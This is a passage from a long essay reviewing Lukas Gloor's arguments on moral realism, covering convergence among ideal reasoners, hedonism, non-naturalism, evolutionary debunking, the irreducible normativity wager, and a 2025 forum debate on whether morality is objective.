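Gloor also considers whether agreement might only show that the reasoners happen to share the same subjective values, and he more or less accepts this. He thinks that without irreducible normativity, any answer in philosophy has to appeal somehow to the way we reason, so it will be subjective in some sense. It would still matter to us that everyone's reflection leads to the same conclusion. This fits his practical aims, but many realists would say that he has described universal agreement with no moral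 reality behind it. He concedes that by the most stringent criteria, only non-naturalism would count as realism.

Gloor's last doubt is that what people find self-evident changes over time, so reasoners born in the seventeenth century might disagree with us. He answers that morality essentially involves an impartial stance, and that past thinkers who didn't take one were answering a different question. He finds surprising foresight among those who did. Jeremy Bentham, an early utilitarian, called for the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women, argued for decriminalising homosexual acts, and thought that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer.

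This is the weakest of the three answers. Bentham is only one philosopher, and we call his views foresight because we now share them. Agreement is also easy to get if you can set aside people who disagree by saying they were answering a different question. Gloor would need a way to tell who is answering the right question before he knows what they conclude. Requiring impartiality is a start, but the population example shows that there is more than one way to be impartial.

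### Pleasure, pain and consciousness

Some realists think everyone already has the evidence that could bring about agreement. Railton's theory is about desires, but Gloor notes that One Compelling Axiology could instead start from the idea that some experiences are good or bad in themselves, and that we can tell by introspection. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette defended such a view in her 2008 dissertation, arguing that pleasure and pain have an "intrinsic normativity" that we can recognise in our own experience, and that this is different from merely wanting or approving of something. Neil Sinhababu says that just as you can look inward at your experience of a lemon's yellow and recognise that it is bright, you can look inward at pleasure and recognise that it is good.

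Sinhababu also uses moral disagreement, Gloor's main evidence, to argue for this view. People disagree so widely about morality that most ways of forming moral beliefs must be unreliable. He thinks introspection about our experiences is the one exception, so we should believe only that pleasure is good and whatever follows from that. This leads to hedonism, the view that only positive and negative experiences are good or bad for someone. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who rejects such views, sees them partly as an attempt to defend realism against doubts about how we could know the facts it posits.

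In the sequence's seventh post, Gloor argues that people use "pleasure is good" for two different claims. The first, which hardly anyone disputes, is that pleasure is, other things equal, always unobjectionable and often something we come to want. The second is that we should pursue pleasure "with an optimizing mindset", so that more pleasure is always better, failing to value some pleasure is a mistake, and no state of mind without pleasure is desirable in itself. We can learn what pleasure feels like through introspection, but the second claim is about how to behave towards pleasure in every part of life. Gloor suspects that hedonists mistake their own attitudes to pleasure for part of the experience.

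One of Gloor's thought experiments concerns two people who promised to spend their lives looking for each other and haven't met for eleven years. Each now believes the other is dead. They are standing in queues a few kilometres apart, about to enter machines that will give each of them a perfect life, including a reunion with a simulated version of the other. You could tell them that the other is alive, but then their reunion would come later. Gloor thinks telling them is at least defensible. He says he would prefer a short, easy life to working hard for millions of years of happiness.

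One reader replied that such cases are much less persuasive when they involve suffering. A world where machines tortured as many creatures as possible would seem as bad as a world could be, and the reader thought other theories of value explain this poorly. The reader also suggested that people confuse what is valuable with things merely connected to experience, such as friendship. Gloor asked whether non-hedonists should then be worse at writing good thought experiments. He proposed having hedonists and non-hedonists each write some and asking judges to guess which group wrote each one.

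Gloor claims that his own lack of interest in a hedonist utopia is enough to refute hedonism as a morality for everyone, if he isn't mistaken. Hedonists would say he is mistaken, so this won't persuade them. His distinction between the two claims is more convincing, because two people can agree about how bad pain feels and still disagree about whether a large pleasure makes up for it, or whether it is good to create more happy people. Gloor also points out that Sinhababu's argument assumes realism, because disagreement shows that somebody is wrong only if there is a correct answer.

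A commenter on the first post made a related suggestion. They leaned towards One Compelling Axiology but thought the first question was whether consciousness is real enough to describe in exact formal terms. They considered this question empirical, since a correct formal theory should let us make new predictions and check them.

One Compelling Axiology has to say which beings matter. If there is no exact fact about which beings are conscious, there may be no exact answer, which could be a problem for the theory. But even if there is such a fact, it would do little to establish the theory. A perfect measure of everyone's pleasure wouldn't settle the population example, and it would miss part of well-being if well-being includes friendship or satisfied desires. Gloor doesn't see why realism about consciousness would imply moral realism, though he grants that it might bring us closer.

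### How much agreement is enough

In a comment, Magnus Vinding asked why Gloor's theory has to be so specific, and why it wouldn't be enough for realism if all ideal reasoners accepted the principle "reduce unnecessary suffering". The principle is simple, but many people who accept it admit that they don't live by it. Some argue that it implies veganism, and Vinding thought one could even use it to argue against colonising space. He also doubted that a more detailed theory would change much in practice, because we are so uncertain about the effects of our actions that it might differ very little from a crude one.

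Gloor called this a fair point. He thought realism would be rather trivial if it required so little, but he allowed that "Maybe my criteria are a bit too strict". He said that agreement on population ethics would already be extremely surprising, even if a few other things stayed underdetermined. Vinding then asked him to imagine that mathematicians agreed only on simple arithmetic such as 2 + 2 = 4, and that everything beyond it was like the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time. He asked whether their agreement on arithmetic would be a trivial reason for realism about mathematics.

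The comparison shows that you can be confident of some truths while other problems remain open, but not that the open problems have answers. In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, Clarke-Doane (2024) defends a realist view of mathematics on which arithmetic is objective, but other mathematical structures come in "myriad variations" with none of them uniquely correct. The moral counterpart would be that some moral claims are simply true, while questions about population have several equally good answers.

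Gloor calls a position like this "minimalist moral realism" and is willing to call it true. He doesn't count it as realism worthy of the name, because it doesn't help effective altruists with questions they still dispute. Yet he suggests that many of them joined the movement because it changed how they saw their lives. I think Vinding wins this argument, because if Gloor is right about that, minimalist realism passes his own test of making a difference, and he can exclude it, as with Railton's view, only because his readers already believe it.

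The word "unnecessary" is a weak spot in Vinding's example. A farmer and a vegan can both accept that we should reduce unnecessary suffering but disagree about whether the suffering of farm animals is necessary. Vinding acknowledges that the implications for space depend on what counts as necessity. So people need to agree on something fairly specific before they can use their agreement to decide what to do, but it can be much less than a complete axiology.

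*Science-informed normativity* (2022) replaces the yes-or-no question with the question of how much people's values converge as they understand the world in better concepts. People once explained disease by curses and now explain it by bacteria, and similar changes can force them to restate what they care about. Suppose an egoist accepts Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. The egoist no longer has a single future self to care about, so a reasonable egoist will start to care about people who are "partially them" and end up closer to a utilitarian.

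Better concepts can also make people's values diverge. Two people might both try hard never to coerce anyone, and both come to think of their own minds as made up of parts that want different things. One decides that using guilt to force yourself to do something is also coercion, the other doesn't, and neither seems unreasonable. Realism and anti-realism are then two ends of a spectrum, depending on how often values converge or diverge.

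This approach suits the evidence better than Gloor's test, and it makes sense of his concession to Vinding because it can give partial agreement some weight. People can also study one change of belief at a time, without a superintelligence or revived philosophers. But the approach has a problem like the one with ideal conditions, since it only counts "reasonable" ways of restating one's values, and people can disagree about what is reasonable. *Science-informed normativity* deals with this by asking whether ideas of rationality would converge too. If they would, we can call a change reasonable when it fits the idea they converge on. Otherwise, there may be no fact about which of the two people was right about guilt.

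## Irreducible normativity: reasons that hold whatever anyone wants

An axiology that all ideal reasoners accepted would matter to people who already want to do good for others. Non-naturalists go further and claim that there are facts about what people have reason to do, that these facts hold whatever anyone wants, and that nobody can restate them in terms of desires, pleasure or anything else a science could study. If they are right, a person who doesn't care about doing good is still overlooking reasons that apply to them.

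Derek Parfit's example of an irreducibly normative claim is that we always have a reason to want to avoid being in agony. Anti-realists can accept this and explain it by psychology, since almost nobody is indifferent to agony, but they have to admit that an alien with a very different mind might have no such reason. Parfit thinks the alien would have the reason anyway. He also thinks we can't define "reason" in other words, and can only convey the concept by getting people to think thoughts that use it. His example concerns a person's own agony, and Gloor likewise applies "irreducible normativity" to selfish goals as well as altruistic ones.

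Non-naturalists accept that two acts can't differ in wrongness unless they also differ in some natural respect, such as how much harm they do. Philosophers call this the supervenience of moral facts on natural facts. So needlessly harming others might always be wrong, even though "wrong" doesn't mean "needlessly harmful".

Gloor compares this to a picture on a computer screen, which can't change unless some pixels do, though many arrangements of pixels can show what looks like the same picture. The analogy fails because a picture is nothing more than its pixels, while non-naturalists think wrongness is something more than the natural facts. A slightly altered picture is also just another picture, but some small change in the natural facts must turn an acceptable act into a wrong one. Gloor finds it strange that such a sharp boundary should exist when nobody can say in physical terms what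 it marks. Naturalists may have sharp boundaries too, but they can say what theirs mark, such as the point where an act starts to reduce total happiness.

Some non-naturalists claim less than this picture suggests. Parfit thought claims about reasons can be objectively true without any moral entities existing, just as he thought mathematical claims can be objectively true without numbers existing anywhere. Tim Scanlon is a constructivist about which acts are right, which he works out by asking what principles people could reasonably reject. Unlike a metaethical constructivist, who thinks morality consists of people's agreement on principles, he thinks the procedure helps us find out which reasons are correct, and he takes those reasons to be irreducible.

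Non-naturalists also tend to mean more by "rational" than Gloor does. On the procedural account, rational people draw the right conclusions from whatever goals they have, so Hume's knave can be perfectly rational. On the substantive account, being rational includes recognising reasons that don't depend on your goals, so the knave is not fully rational. Gloor suspects that this account is circular, because philosophers explain substantive rationality in terms of these reasons and these reasons in terms of substantive rationality. Parfit could consistently reply that he never offered a definition, but that doesn't help anyone who says they don't understand the concept.

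### The charge of queerness

John Mackie argued that non-natural moral facts would be too "queer" to believe in, meaning too unlike anything else we know of. They might have no effects on the world, or only effects that natural facts already explain. We might have no way to detect them, and their connection to human motivation would be mysterious.

Russ Shafer-Landau replies that morality isn't the only field with irreducible facts. Nothing makes the correct standards of logic true, he says; "they simply are true". He also compares moral properties to mental ones. On some theories of mind, being in pain isn't identical to any physical state, though nobody could be in pain without a physical state that realises it. Hallvard Lillehammer, reviewing Shafer-Landau's book, wrote of these supposed companions in guilt that "none of them are obviously innocent". Philosophers dispute realism about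 logic and the mind too. So the comparisons should reassure people who already accept irreducible facts in those fields, but they give others little reason to accept any.

Even if irreducible moral facts exist, it is hard to see how we could know them. Philosophers of mathematics face a similar difficulty, called the Benacerraf-Field problem. If numbers have no effects on us, it is puzzling that our beliefs about them are so reliable. Sharon Street makes the problem worse for morality by asking how evolution's influence on our moral attitudes relates to the moral facts. If there is no relation, our attitudes could match the facts only by luck. If there is one, evolution must have favoured people who could detect moral facts, but a simpler explanation seems to be that evolution favoured attitudes that helped people survive and reproduce.

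Gloor finds this argument forceful but not decisive. One commenter thought he had accepted the evolutionary story too quickly. That story can't be used to dismiss belief in objective morality if the belief isn't an evolved trait. There is little evidence that people evolved a special faculty for moral thought, and moral judgment may come from more general abilities. Surveys also suggest that most people treat some moral questions, such as murder, as objective and others, such as abortion, as relative.

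Bentham's Bulldog defends realism by arguing that evolution gave us a general ability to reason. We then used it to work out moral truths, much as we worked out that there are infinitely many primes. This would explain why people hold moral beliefs with no obvious survival value, such as that distant strangers matter as much as neighbours. But an anti-realist can also explain those beliefs as the result of clever people trying to make their evolved concern for others consistent. Realists would still need to show that this reasoning tracks moral facts and doesn't just make attitudes more consistent.

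Finally, a sceptic might grant that the facts exist and ask why they should affect what anyone does. Shafer-Landau answers with moral rationalism, the view that moral obligations "are or entail reasons for action". He thinks moral beliefs can motivate people on their own, though other motives may be stronger. On this view, the sceptic is ignoring reasons for action, but pointing this out is unlikely to sway someone who doesn't care about reasons of that kind.

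To convince Gloor, a non-naturalist would have to justify believing in a realm of normative facts separate from the physical world, explain how we could reliably know about it, and show that irreducible normativity is a meaningful concept. The first demand fits Parfit poorly, since he denied there was such a realm. The third is the most basic, because there is no point in looking for evidence of something if nobody can say what it would be.

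### A view that is hard to place

The commenter who leaned towards intersubjectivism was influenced by the philosopher Joshua Gert, and the resulting view is a test case for where non-naturalism begins. On this view, the rules of morality are those that rational people would advocate, and being rational involves being averse to certain basic harms, including pain, death, disability and loss of freedom. Almost everyone has these aversions and is puzzled by people who don't. The commenter compared harm to colour. A flower's being red consists only in ordinary speakers being disposed to see it and label it as red, but an individual can still get its colour wrong.

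Gloor pointed out that this is a substantive concept of rationality, and said he thinks such concepts always belong under non-naturalism. The commenter didn't see why. Parfit treats reasons as brute facts, but the commenter explained these reasons by saying that people shared an aversion to harms and, as they developed language, coined words for the things that provoked it. Whether this origin makes the facts natural depends partly on whether psychology and linguistics count as natural sciences.

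The commenter has the stronger argument here. Gloor conflates two claims, that reasons can hold regardless of a person's own desires and that nobody can explain reasons in other terms. The Gert-inspired view accepts the first and seems to reject the second. On this view, someone who wants to be in pain is irrational, but only because of how nearly everyone else responds to pain. The boundary of irreducible normativity therefore depends on which claim we use to draw it. In the third post of his sequence, Gloor admits that he doesn't understand the distinction between naturalism and non-naturalism well enough, and he directs his final argument at both.

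### What could an irreducible reason be?

The third post considers three ways to understand irreducible reasons and finds a problem with each. On one of these, all we know about such reasons is that they make some actions things we ought to do. Gloor calls them "super-reasons". For all we know, we might have a super-reason to clap our hands three times every Friday, or to do something abhorrent. We care about kindness and about believing what is true, and we call these things right. Gloor argues that if "right" meant only what super-reasons support, the word would lose everything that made us care about it.

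Derek Shiller made a similar point in reply to Bentham's Bulldog. He said that if an oracle announced that torturing babies is good, and nothing else he knew had changed, he wouldn't change his moral views at all. He also wondered how a realist could rule out unknown norms about brushing one's teeth that have nothing to do with hygiene and might even outweigh morality.

Parfit would say that his reasons are nothing like this. When Stephen Darwall objected that non-naturalists make acting for reasons look like a fascination with a metaphysical category, Parfit answered that anyone who had his concept of a reason would find it perfectly intelligible to want to act on one. Gloor replies that Parfit's examples seem compelling because they are self-evident. Parfit imagines a person who cares about their future except for what happens on Tuesdays, and everyone agrees this is silly. If irreducible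 reasons only support principles that almost everybody already accepts, learning that they exist would change very little.

A reader noted that people often accept a moral principle but fail to act on it. Believing that the principle is irreducibly true might give them extra motivation. This is a fair objection to calling such reasons pointless in practice, though psychologists would have to test whether the belief has that effect.

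Gloor thinks the most promising option is that the obvious examples are the visible parts of a larger structure, like rocks on Mount Fuji seen through cloud. We could then learn from them how to settle the hard cases. But people can learn a precise concept from examples only if they also have the right background theory. Someone who knows basic chemistry and learns the formula H2O can tell that steam is water and dry ice isn't. With the word "game", by contrast, a child who has only seen games with a single winner will form a different concept from one who has played games that everybody wins together, and nothing makes either concept correct. To show that "reason" is more like "H2O", realists would have to offer a specific moral theory that stands out from its rivals. Their position would then depend on agreement among ideal reasoners, which Gloor considers the evidence for naturalism too.

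Gloor bases this on the principle that if we don't know how a concept refers, "it doesn't do so at all", which is too strong. People talked successfully about water long before they knew chemistry, because they could point to samples of it. Naturalists can say the same about goodness. Non-naturalists have more trouble, since it isn't clear how anyone could point to a fact that has no effects. So the argument works better against non-naturalism than against realism in general. The same goes for Gloor's further claim that a realist can't be thoroughly uncertain about which moral theory is true.

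One reader sympathetic to realism agreed that a realist who asserts only that "pain is bad" doesn't have enough "material to work with" for the theory to refer to anything. But the reader thought that a concept can be more or less coherent, and that evidence for it can build up gradually. For example, an ancient Egyptian surveyor who knew nothing of proofs could reasonably suspect that there were mathematical facts, because the same answers kept turning up. The reader saw similar hints of ethical facts in the overlap Parfit found between rival theories.

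Gloor was pleased that the argument appealed to a realist, and agreed that the dispute now depended on convergence, which he doubts. The reader then argued that if there are no facts about what we ought to believe, nobody is justified in believing anti-realism. Gloor had already answered that this assumes the realist's notion of justification. He said anti-realists can still hold beliefs that fit the evidence, and that they treat standards of evidence as starting points that need no further support. The reader conceded that the argument wouldn't persuade a committed anti-realist, but thought it should persuade someone undecided between the two accounts.

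The reader added that nobody can imagine experts disagreeing about everything we should believe, including that 2 + 2 = 4. But experts' agreement about the sum doesn't settle whether there is also an irreducible fact that people ought to believe it.

### Acting as if it were true

Some people accept that irreducible normativity is probably an illusion but think they should bet on it anyway. Gloor (2020), in *Why the Irreducible Normativity Wager (Mostly) Fails*, traces this wager to an argument by Michael Huemer. Huemer holds that if something would give you a reason to act if it were true, even a small chance that it is true gives you some reason to act. Suppose your self-interest favours buying a watch, and you think there is a 1% chance that you have a moral reason to give the money to charity. Huemer concludes that you certainly have at least a weak moral reason to give.

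That reason is too weak to stop you from buying the watch. The wager becomes stronger if the alternative is no irreducible reasons at all. Several effective altruists told Gloor they felt that nothing would matter in that case. They would then have nothing to lose by acting as if such reasons existed, however unlikely they thought that was.

One of Gloor's three replies is that if irreducible normativity is incoherent, like a square circle, we can't guess what it would require us to do. He grants that modesty should make us less sure that it is incoherent, since 56.4% of philosophers in one survey accepted or leaned towards moral realism. But that figure includes naturalists.

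He takes the next reply from William MacAskill. Anti-realists say that acts have no objective value, which is different from having a value of zero. Suppose you are 99% confident in anti-realism and give 1% to a theory on which a donation is worth 100. The donation's expected value is 0.99 × undefined + 0.01 × 100, which is undefined, as is the expected value of every other act. One commenter suggested avoiding the sum by choosing whatever some theories favour and none oppose, but then noticed that this requires complete certainty that no theory favours the opposite choice, which is hard to justify.

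Gloor considers only the last reply decisive. The wager assumes that acts matter infinitely more if irreducible reasons exist, but no neutral standard supports this assumption. Anti-realists also care about things, and failing to protect those things can be a catastrophe by their own standards.

The "mostly" in the title refers to an exception for people whose deepest personal goal is to do whatever irreducible reasons require. Anti-realists think people should act on what they care about most, so even they would have to tell such a person to accept the wager. Gloor calls this "metaethical fanaticism" and has met two effective altruists who claimed to hold it. A commenter who thought realism unlikely, but felt that "just arbitrary" moral reasons would matter far less, wondered whether the wager worked for them. Gloor agreed that it does for anyone who gives that feeling nearly total weight.

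Gloor also doesn't address a milder wager, on which acts would matter only somewhat more if irreducible reasons existed. Someone who gives such reasons a 20% chance, and feels that acts would matter ten times as much if they existed, would give that possibility a weight of 2 (0.2 × 10) and the alternative a weight of 0.8. The question would still matter considerably to this person, even without infinite stakes.

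### The 2025 debate

In June 2025 Bentham's Bulldog opened a forum debate titled "Morality is Objective". In that debate, realism required only that some moral truths be stance-independent, whether or not ideal reasoners would agree on them. Expressivists can sound like realists by this definition too. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defended realism in the debate, pointed out that many expressivists will sincerely say that hitting a baby with a hammer is wrong whatever anyone thinks, but mean only that they oppose it whatever anyone thinks.

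Bentham's Bulldog also argued from cases. Someone wants to eat a car, knowing that it will hurt and that they won't enjoy it. An anti-realist has to say that this person has no reason to stop, which seems absurd. Procrastination is a less troublesome case because it usually frustrates the person's other goals, so an anti-realist can call it procedurally irrational. The car-eater is a problem only if they have no desire to avoid the pain, and it is hard to imagine a human like that. Another participant observed that the cases mostly concern self-interest, so a realist would still need to argue that we have similar reasons to care about other people.

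Chappell's best argument concerned belief. A thing is "grue" if it is green and first observed before 2030, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. We expect the emeralds found after 2030 to be green, and Chappell thinks this is reasonable even if they all turn out to be blue. Merely wanting true beliefs gives us no reason to prefer "green" to "grue", so there seems to be a further fact about which expectation the evidence supports. If we accept irreducible facts about what to believe, irreducible facts about what to do are less strange.

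Peter Wildeford replied that "reasonable" means reasonable for someone who wants accurate beliefs, a goal so widely shared that it no longer feels like a goal. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because people who predict grue emeralds want accurate beliefs too. Wildeford would also have to take the preference for "green" as a starting point, as Gloor does with his own standards of reasoning. That position is consistent, but it implies that someone who predicts grue emeralds would be violating our standards and making no further mistake, just like the alien who doesn't mind agony. When Chappell insisted that people also disagree about which standards are really warranted, Wildeford asked, "Really warranted by what?" Gloor similarly doubts whether irreducible normativity means anything.

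Gloor also took part in the debate and voted 65% agreement with "Morality is Objective", but he commented that anti-realism is "obviously true or we're using words differently". He added that he would have voted 0% on the strictest meanings of "objective".
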